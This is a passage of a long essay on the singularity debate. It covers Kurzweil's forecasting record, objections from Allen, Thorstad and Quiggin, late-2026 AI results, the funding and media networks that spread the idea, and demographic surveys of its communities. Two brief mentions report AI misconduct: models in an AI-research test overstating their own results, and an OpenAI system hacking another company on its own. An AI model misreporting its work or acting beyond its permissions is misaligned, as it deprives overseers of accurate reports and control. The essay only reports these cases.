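The fall from 42 to 24 percent probably overstates how much worse Kurzweil did. The first panel counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, two years late. For the second, Armstrong's instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a prediction to be true in 2019 itself and told assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil lost a few hits as a result, since he had expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely, as they suddenly did in 2020. Still, the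 predictions would hardly have done well even with two extra years, since more than half of the judgments were a flat "false".

### What counts as a correct prediction

Kurzweil and his graders often agree about the facts but disagree about what his predictions meant. In his 2010 review, he marked correct his prediction that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing hearing aids, music players clipped to shirts, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To grade this, he imagined someone at a desk and counted the separate processors inside each device. Even then he got only "close to a dozen", but he marked the prediction essentially correct.

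Some of Kurzweil's defenses are better. He points out that he made his predictions by decade, and that critics who reject a forecast usually expect it to be off by decades or centuries, not three years. In 1999 he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and when he wrote his review, IBM was building one to begin operating in 2012. His prediction was somewhat useful as a guide to the general direction of computing, but it would have misled someone planning to buy a computer in 2009.

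How a grader divides the text also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first part false and the second true, so half of a failed prediction counted as a success. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who separates them records four failures for what might be counted as one. A stricter reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, estimated Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent.

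Nobody has a good baseline for any of these percentages. Some of the statements were nearly certain to come true, such as the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, which got the 2019 panel's best rating. Others were specific and surprising for 1999. Many also depend on the same trend, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. Armstrong and his colleagues thought 42 percent impressive for predictions this specific, but were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which they took as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback.

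### Better on software than on bodies

Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had looked at both decades, said Kurzweil's predictions about software did better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation, glasses that display live captions and the wide use of neural networks had arrived, some only just before 2019, but carbon nanotube computer chips had not.

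Kurzweil's forecasts were particularly weak on virtual reality. Five statements received a verdict of false from every assessor in the 2019 panel who judged them, and all five concerned virtual presence. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye, and a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. He was right that computing would get cheap enough for much better displays, but forecasters can't tell from the price of computing whether people will want to wear them.

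This pattern fits poorly with a theory based on hardware prices. Armstrong and his colleagues reasonably concluded from the 2009 results that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserved more trust than his personal judgment. But the 2019 results suggest that the model helps mainly with problems that more computing can solve, and little with products that also depend on new materials, human bodies or public taste.

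### Does the curve have to continue?

Part of Kurzweil's evidence that change is accelerating came from historical milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Modis, who contributed to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, objects that choosing milestones is subjective and that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

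The mathematics supports Modis insofar as an S-curve and an exponential are indistinguishable in early data. When a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it lies that same percentage below the exponential it followed at the start. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the 1 percent gap is far too small to see in a century of computer prices, yet the quantity can double fewer than seven more times before it reaches the ceiling. Growth can therefore be about to slow down even when an exponential fits the past data very well.

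Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but replies that another technology will take over. In his 2010 review, he says he expects this to continue for computing because storing or processing a bit needs so little matter and energy that physical limits are very far away. He also answers people who mocked his law of accelerating returns by asking when razors would have eight blades, saying that the law applies only to information technologies. This restriction makes the law more plausible, but the law then covers medicine or manufacturing only to the extent that they become information technologies.

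Armstrong and colleagues tested the law's two versions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The version covering all of evolution does badly. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, so it is hard to believe that a general law fixed the timing of such events. The version covering only computing holds up better, since it is hard to think of a recent history in which industrial civilization survived and computers did not improve exponentially.

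Kurzweil's stronger claim, that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, has fared worse, as the last decade of chip prices shows. Luu argues that Kurzweil could have known better at the time. Chip makers were briefly beating their own roadmap, but Luu, who followed those roadmaps, recalls that engineers widely expected this to be temporary. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the speed gains they once had. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve but paid little attention to what caused it.

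### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people can get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would happen by 2045. Kurzweil had stressed understanding the brain, but Allen described a "complexity brake" on that route, in which each further step takes more work because a natural system proves more complicated the more scientists learn about it.

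In his answer, reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complains that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. Against Allen's complexity brake, he repeats his argument that the genome is too small to specify a brain as complicated as Allen suggests. He also denies that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

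The genome argument leaves open how long neuroscientists will need to work out the brain's design, which was Allen's question. The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve very fast once people know what they want to compute. Neither reply shows that anyone would understand the brain by 2029.

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, gave a better reply. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argued that engineers can build machines without understanding how intelligence works. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, since a scan might let people simulate a brain they could not explain. In practice, AI companies took the third of Allen's routes. They trained large neural networks on text and let the training process find the solution, and they still understand only parts of what those networks learned. Allen may well have been right about neuroscience,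 but AI developers turned out not to need the route his brake slowed.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to the intelligence explosion. He points out that good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step, such as a physical experiment, can hold up a whole research process, and that exponential growth in computing power often produces only linear growth in performance. On this view, machines that improve themselves would need more and more effort for each improvement, just as people do.

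The technologist Ramez Naam has tried to put numbers on this. Suppose that designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, so that a designer four times as intelligent can build something only twice as good. Naam concludes that a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This is too pessimistic. By the same reckoning, the team could have built only its own equal, yet it has just built something twice as intelligent. If people at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, the rule gives

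1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → …

and the sequence approaches 4. Each machine is better than the last, but improvement fades out. If difficulty rises only in proportion to intelligence, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit.

The disagreement therefore turns on a number that nobody has measured, namely how fast the difficulty rises. The calculation also holds everything else fixed. AI companies can add chips and run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes up for some loss in returns, just as hiring more researchers did in the chip industry. Thorstad's evidence makes an explosion less likely than Good's argument suggests, without showing that progress would stop near the human level. Naam himself was still arguing in September 2026 that an explosion was not imminent, in a guest post that Smith (2026) discusses in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

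### Would cheap computing transform the economy?

Economists have asked what would happen if computing became almost free. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), written when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the Australian economist John Quiggin dismissed most of the book but took its argument from Moore's law seriously. He noted that progress outside computing had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and his copy of the book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken his great-grandfather by steamship.

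Whether computing transforms everything else depends, he argued, on the elasticity of demand for it, meaning how strongly people's use of computing responds to a fall in its price. Write the elasticity as ε. If the price falls by half, the amount people buy rises by a factor of 2^ε, and their total spending changes by a factor of

2^(ε − 1).

If ε is 1.5, ten halvings of the price of computing multiply spending on it by 32. Computing then makes up a growing share of the economy, and economic growth speeds up toward the pace of Moore's law. If ε is 0.5, the same fall in price cuts spending to 1/32 of its original level, so computing becomes nearly free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth stays at its familiar rate only if ε is very close to 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge and estimated that the true value was slightly above 1.

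He also offered a reason why it might stay close to 1. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the computing used for the one before, so even exponential growth in computing brings only steady progress.

William Nordhaus, an American economist, later built a growth model to study a similar question, how easily information and machines can replace other goods and workers. If they can do so easily enough, growth accelerates without limit, and signs of this should appear in economic statistics beforehand. Nordhaus found one such sign, a rise in the share of income going to owners of capital. But productivity growth had not accelerated, and most of his other tests were also negative, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests need repeating because his data predate today's AI systems, but they are still a better check on Kurzweil's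 economic claims than measurements of chip speed.

Quiggin returned to his review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), with the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Six weeks later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied the review's argument to the AI boom. He thinks AI is likely to transform some fields radically, including coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. If so, companies will lose most of the money they have put into giant data centers. He calls this "a bit more plausible" than an AI takeover of the economy and adds that no one can tell for sure.

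Buyers have spent more on AI chips as computing has got cheaper, which appears to support an elasticity above 1. But those purchases mostly reflect the demand that companies expect from their customers later, and Quiggin doubts that this demand will appear.

### Late 2026 against the 2029 forecast

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Kurzweil's date. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The result means that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can beat the standard approximations even slightly, unless a widely held assumption of computer science is false. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. A machine that can do this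 has passed nearly every human at mathematics, where people had expected human insight to matter most.

The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is more mixed, and it matters more for what happens after 2029. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

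These tests suggest that AI is better at solving a hard, precisely stated problem than at deciding which experiment is worth running. Mathematics suits it well because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast requires a machine that matches people in every field, and his 2002 bet with Mitch Kapor has three more years to run. On the evidence so far, AI is likely to reach human-level performance in many fields by 2029 and has already done so in some, but whether it will do so in all fields remains an open question.

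*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that the forecast relies on machines that build smarter machines, and that nobody can say exactly what operations such machines would have to carry out. If people knew, she reasons, they would have built one already. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same Stockholm institute, replies that her argument would rule out forecasting almost any invention. Recent experience supports him. Nobody could have listed the steps of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before an AI found it, and developers train models without specifying the operations that the models will learn.

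People who accept the same data can also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In the comments on Quiggin's 2005 review, Tyler Emerson, one of Kurzweil's supporters, argued that after a hundred years of exponential growth, anyone who expected it to slow had to show why. Another reader replied that Kurzweil himself expected the trend to end eventually, so he had to show why it would last another thirty years. Neither disputed the data, so more figures on chip prices would not have settled the disagreement. This helps explain why the argument has changed so little in twenty years.

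### Merger, nanotechnology and longer lives

Success in mathematics is weak evidence for the rest of Kurzweil's program. Brain-linking robots and indefinite lifespans depend on engineering in the physical world and inside human bodies, where his forecasting record is poor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues more generally in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people should think harder about what it would take to build enormous physical projects.

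Nanotechnology was already behind schedule in 2005. Quiggin observed that year that the word had come to cover ordinary chips with very small features, while the atom-by-atom manufacturing that its early advocates promised had produced no visible results. Kurzweil usually answers that sufficiently advanced AI will solve such problems. It may, but the history of computer prices then no longer supports the forecast, which depends entirely on what superintelligence could do.

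Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy are easier to check. In 1999 he predicted that it would exceed one hundred by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, quotes this prediction and gives the actual American figure as 78.9 years, which had been falling. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within a decade. He said people who stayed ahead of that curve could then expect to live indefinitely. Luu found that the real gain at the time was 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, fifteen years after making the prediction, Kurzweil had moved the expected date back eighteen years, from 2011 to 2029.

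## How did the idea spread, and who controlled the channels?

The idea of the singularity spread through small organizations whose founders, donors and speakers often took part in one another's projects. The first was an email list that anyone could join. Later ones charged tuition, selected their members or relied on a few rich donors. The founders of two leading AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, had close ties to this circle. The public could buy Kurzweil's books and see a film about him, but few people had any say in who spoke at the conferences or which projects got money.

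### From a mailing list to a conference

In the 1990s, much of the discussion took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group based in California. Subscribers included Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later moved to Oxford. The list cost almost nothing to run and no committee chose its contributors, though in its early years few people outside universities and technology companies had email.

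Kurzweil's work reached the list from outside. In February 2001, a subscriber admitted that the summary of Kurzweil's next book had "hooked" him with its opening line, which promised $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood it. Molloy then posted the full summary in case it disappeared from the web. In it, Kurzweil credited von Neumann, Good and Vinge rather than claiming to have invented the idea of the singularity.

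He also said that event organizers often paired him with Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose alarmed cover story in *Wired* magazine had responded to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The organizers cast Kurzweil as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy against people who doubted that the technology was feasible. One panelist, for example, thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil and Joy largely agreed that such machines could be built, but disagreed about what to do with them.

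Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its early funding. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first set out to build a superhuman AI and later worked on how to make one safe. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its largest donor in the late 2000s, and Kurzweil joined its board.

From 2006, the institute organized the Singularity Summit and chose its speakers. The first summit, at Stanford University, was free and drew more than a thousand people. Kurzweil gave the main talk, and Thiel, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part. The organizers also invited two prominent skeptics, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Later summits in San Francisco and New York sold tickets, often for several hundred dollars.

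The summits also put speakers in touch with investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the 2010 summit and used the occasion to meet Thiel. He became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

### A school, a film and a job at Google

Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. It was never an accredited university. It rented space at a NASA research center in Silicon Valley, and Google was among its first corporate backers. Its first summer course, in 2009, lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000 before scholarships. The staff picked 40 students from more than 1,000 applicants. Executives could pay for shorter programs. In 2012, the school acquired the Singularity Summit, the main conference on the idea.

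The documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) was much easier to access. Barry Ptolemy directed it and his company co-produced it. Its theatrical run opened in February 2011 at the Time-Life Building in New York, the same week *Time* magazine ran a cover story on the singularity that cited the film. Kurzweil answered questions at screenings in five American cities and London, and promoted the film on Fox News, CNN and *The Colbert Report*. Anyone could then rent it on iTunes. Ptolemy included several people who feared the outcome of the singularity, among them the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicts a war between those who want to build godlike machines and those who don't. The only two women in the main cast list are Kurzweil's mother and his wife.

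Kurzweil's job at Google gave him a different kind of platform. In 2017, he was the closing speaker at a conference for younger members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organization that selects its members. A private foundation helped pay for the membership program. In the Council's transcript, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, the host, *Wired* editor Nicholas Thompson, introduces him as a director of engineering at Google whose early books were "96 percent, 98 percent accurate", a higher figure than Kurzweil's own most generous count.

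Thompson told the 300 people present that they would be making some of the most important policy decisions, and pointed out that some of them worked in Congress and the White House. Kurzweil advised them to guide the technology rather than ban or slow it. He mentioned that the head of the International Monetary Fund had recently asked him why computing's gains didn't show up in productivity statistics. By this stage he could reach people in power without holding his own conference.

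### Bostrom's book and the AI safety network

Bostrom took the idea into academic philosophy. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile history of the movement in Current Affairs, says that Kurzweil popularized the idea of superintelligent machines, but Bostrom made people take the intelligence explosion seriously as a threat. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who made a similar case, spoke at the United Nations and wrote bestsellers.

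Some readers of these warnings responded by starting companies to build the kind of AI the warnings described. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in early 2015 and founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others that December. In 2023, he wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, helped DeepMind raise money and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise traces Altman's decision to the writings of people who feared AI would end in disaster.

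Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, provided most of the early money for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, names two of the biggest donors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz committed billions to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange, set up the FTX Future Fund and was later convicted of fraud. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board.

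Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how four activities sustain this community and support one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a student joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI safety and takes a job building language models, while still getting research ideas from the community's forums. Members who move into companies, universities and policy groups bring the same ideas with them. The community survived the collapse of Bankman-Fried's fund in 2022.

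One donor can pay for most of this path, even if a newcomer gets advice, training and introductions from separate organizations. By 2023, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses, and Open Philanthropy's fellowship financed many of their student leaders, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). A group's typical budget for food, books, software and a retreat is about $7,500. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an employee of Coefficient Giving lists other projects it has funded, including the career advisers 80,000 Hours, the courses run by BlueDot Impact, the research training program MATS and several conferences.

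People also hold posts in several of these organizations over their careers. AI Watch, a database of the field, links the researcher Paul Christiano to nine, including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute, and Bostrom to seven. Such overlap is normal in a small specialty and doesn't make anyone's arguments wrong, but a donor, a reviewer and an applicant may know each other well and share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers publish their data and methods, so that outsiders can check claims that the community might otherwise accept on trust.

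The donors' priorities affect which questions get studied. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes their spending as unusually focused on technical problems compared with social ones. Cost may be part of the reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

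The network's hold on the debate has probably weakened since 2023. Government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy at about that time, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Opinion on Twitter is also more divided than one would expect from a single funding network. *AI discourse analyzed* used an AI model to summarize 400,000 posts from about 740 leading accounts and sort them into five camps, which included people who want to build more capable systems quickly, supporters of open-source AI, and skeptics of the whole approach. Because the study covered only the most prominent accounts, it provides little evidence about people without a large following.

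### Whom journalists quote

Most people learn about AI from the news, where reporters decide who gets to speak. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analyzed 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. About a third of the sources came from industry, more than from any other group. Academics accounted for around 17 percent, the figure that the institute took as its starting point in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

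The imbalance was larger at the *New York Times*. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people quoted in the newspaper's articles worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, 61 percent worked in the industry and 3.5 percent worked for civil society organizations. Reporters tended to quote insiders as experts on what a technology could do, and to present academics and nonprofit leaders as skeptics or contrarians. The need to quote companies about their own new products doesn't explain why academics with relevant knowledge appeared mainly as dissenters.

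Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, compared one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Business voices and scientists both spoke often, although the researchers had expected business to dominate and scientists to be less prominent. Journalists also supplied much of the context. Compared with human coders, software overcounted politicians, because an article can name a minister without quoting one. Studies that rely on automatic name counts may therefore make the debate look more political than it is.

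Reporters can quote many industry sources and still be critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, which found more nuance and criticism than earlier accounts of AI hype had suggested. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covers 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. Coders rated 47 percent of them positive and 32 percent neutral, which leaves at most 21 percent negative. They recorded each article's tone and subject, but not who was quoted.

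These researchers studied AI news in general, and only a small part of it concerns the singularity. Zai and colleagues categorized stories that present AI as salvation or apocalypse as "boon and bane", but stories about progress and economic effects were more common. So before ChatGPT, companies' everyday announcements probably shaped newspaper readers' picture of AI more than Kurzweil or Bostrom did.

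### How much of this was Kurzweil's doing?

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho gives Kurzweil a large share of the credit, or blame, for the idea's spread. He argues that Kurzweil's audacity planted the idea among intellectuals, and that Yudkowsky and the Less Wrong forum then drew attention to the danger of machines surpassing people. When ChatGPT appeared, journalists and politicians already had a story to fit it into. Donoho thinks that many intellectuals may have disagreed in private but few spread a rival account, and that a sober account would have spread less widely anyway. He dates Kurzweil's singularity to around 2030, but that is close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and Kurzweil places the singularity itself fifteen years later.

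Donoho argues that machine learning progressed rapidly because researchers had learned to share data, share code that anyone could rerun, and compete on public leaderboards. A good idea could then spread within days. Outsiders saw a steady stream of advances and assumed that some mysterious power had emerged inside the big laboratories. He suggests that a different technique could have taken deep learning's place if it had won the 2012 image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous. His explanation fits the 2010s well but later years less well, because progress has continued even though the leading companies now keep their best models and many of their methods secret.

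His claim about Kurzweil's influence doesn't depend on that explanation, but the evidence for the claim is mixed. The fear of machines taking over is older than Kurzweil's books. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Good and Vinge also preceded Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky published his first essay on the singularity in 1996, three years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This line of thought would very likely exist even if Kurzweil had never written about the singularity, though perhaps with a smaller audience.

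The timing of news coverage also suggests that the technology itself helped spread the idea. Zai and colleagues note that AI got little media attention until the early 2010s, and that coverage then rose sharply. They mention the revival of neural networks as a possible cause, though the reasons are unclear. Kurzweil's bestseller had been out since 2005, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) likewise lists both old concerns about a singularity and the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure as motives for AI safety research.

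Kurzweil's influence is easiest to see in the vocabulary and dates that journalists use. When Altman and Musk revived talk of the singularity in July 2026, Fortune (2026) explained the word by citing Kurzweil's 2005 book and his predictions for 2029 and 2045. AI's recent abilities gave journalists a reason to raise the subject, and they could describe it in terms Kurzweil had already made familiar.

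### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) combines ideas from several of these writers without naming any of them. He says humanity is past the "event horizon", the image Yudkowsky associated with Vinge. He describes scientists using AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which was Good's mechanism. The smooth exponential curve and the slow merging of people with machines are Kurzweil's ideas. Altman expects the process to feel manageable, with wonders quickly becoming routine.

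He wants researchers to work out how to make AI pursue what people collectively want, and then wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", but doesn't explain how society would decide. Two years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI had called for people around the world to set such bounds democratically and admitted that it didn't yet know how to arrange this.

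Altman has since placed the singularity at different points. ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he declared it had arrived and called it "awesome for the world", days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. On December 6, he said that people were "on the eve of the singularity". The term has no measurable threshold, so he can make all of these statements, but they are hard to use as evidence of how far AI has come.

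His position on limits has changed more than his terminology. On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

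Altman repeated the case a week later on a podcast owned by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. One of the firm's founders helped interview him. Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, so there had to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. He called himself a natural accelerationist who had come to this view with regret.

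Reporters differed on who Altman thought should set the limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, describes an agreement among AI labs. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes limits that governments would impose. An agreement among labs would leave the decision with a handful of companies, while government limits would give voters at least an indirect say. Altman doesn't expect the limits to be permanent in either case, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

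## Who has taken part in the debate?

Several communities close to the singularity debate have surveyed their members, though nobody keeps a register of everyone who takes part. Most respondents were men, from about 69 percent of effective altruists to about 90 percent of transhumanists. Most were also white, and many had university degrees. The debate has widened since 2023, as open letters about AI have gathered signatures from well outside these communities, but the heads of AI companies still get much of the attention.

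### The transhumanists

The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded, surveyed its members several times in its first decade. More than 1,100 of them responded in 2004 and 2005, according to the sociologist Hughes (2007) in *H+ and Religion*. The membership was fairly international. About 45 percent lived in the United States, compared with 87 percent of the 120 people in the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011).

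In the association's third survey, released in January 2008, 90 percent of the respondents were male. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, found that figure predictable and was more struck that almost a third expected new technologies to bring "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". That is close to a belief in the singularity, though a gloomy one. Reynolds doesn't say how many members answered, so it's hard to know how reliable the 90 percent figure is.

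In July 2012, the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist foundation, paid for an online questionnaire that drew 818 responses in nine days. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 90.1 percent of respondents were male and 85.4 percent were white, while 3.3 percent were Asian and 1 percent Black. Of the respondents, 55.2 percent were under 30, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. The largest occupational group, at 27.8 percent, worked in computing or mathematics.

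Asked about the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 percent of these respondents chose accelerating progress followed by the singularity. Kurzweil was the person they admired second most, after the physicist Stephen Hawking. But many transhumanists have other interests, such as living longer, and some dismiss the singularity altogether. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, published by a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, reports that 58 percent of the radical leftists in its own survey supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 percent of the other respondents.

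Pellissier found his respondents largely through friends. One supporter told his thousands of followers on Facebook, Twitter and Google+ about the survey, and another told 5,000 Facebook friends. The editor of Kurzweil's own website declined to post a link because she had doubts about privacy and the survey's methods. A survey shared this way reaches people who resemble those who share it, so the 90 percent figure comes from a few overlapping social networks and may not hold for everyone who sympathized with the movement.

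For his doctoral thesis, *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018), the sociologist James MacFarlane spent 24 months attending futurist meetups, conferences and a life-extension festival in Britain and the United States. He recruited people he met and then people they recommended. Of the 30 interviewees and survey respondents whose gender he reports, 27 were men. All were white, and all were either in full-time higher education or in highly skilled jobs.

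The crowds he observed were also mostly white, male and well off, but their ages varied widely by event. City meetups attracted young professionals. At the life-extension festival, he estimated that far fewer than a tenth of attendees were born after the baby boom, almost the reverse of the Terasem figures. An online survey reaches people who spend a lot of time online, and a festival about postponing death attracts older people who can afford the trip. Both groups had a high share of men.

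MacFarlane noticed that organizers themselves sometimes raised the shortage of women, which frustrated them. He saw much less concern about the shortage of people who weren't white, though it was just as visible at nearly every site. One regular at a New York group told him that many people came looking for investments and that events about philosophy drew smaller crowds.

### LessWrong, effective altruists and AI researchers

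LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, is closer to the superintelligence part of the debate. Its readers have argued for years about intelligence explosions and how to survive one, though many come for other subjects. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* reported that 89 percent of the 1,090 readers who took the forum's census that year were male and 8.4 percent female. The balance had barely changed by the 2024 census, despite growing public interest in AI. In that census, 91.6 percent said they had been assigned male at birth and 8.4 percent female. By gender identity, 11.7 percent were women, including transgender women.

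The 2024 census had 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016. Its organizer partly blamed the drop on promoting it less during a busy December. Just under half of the respondents lived in the United States, and well over half worked or studied in computing.

Effective altruism influences the debate more directly, because its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Of the 2,078 people who answered the movement's 2024 survey, 68.8 percent were men, 26.3 percent women and 4 percent non-binary. Three quarters were white. Women made up a larger share of recent joiners than of earlier ones, which could mean that the movement was recruiting more women or that women were more likely to leave. The movement also works on global poverty and animal welfare, so these figures may not describe the members who work on AI.

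| Group | Date | Responses | How people were recruited | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association | Released January 2008 | Not given | Members | 90% | |
| Terasem survey | July 2012 | 818 | Social media and transhumanist websites | 90.1% | 85.4% |
| LessWrong | 2011 | 1,090 | Volunteers from the forum | 89% | |
| LessWrong | 2023 | 558 | Volunteers, three quarters from the forum itself | 89.3% (at birth) | 78.9% (non-Hispanic) |
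| LessWrong | 2024 | 279 | Volunteers, mainly readers of the forum | 91.6% (at birth) | 77.9% (non-Hispanic) |
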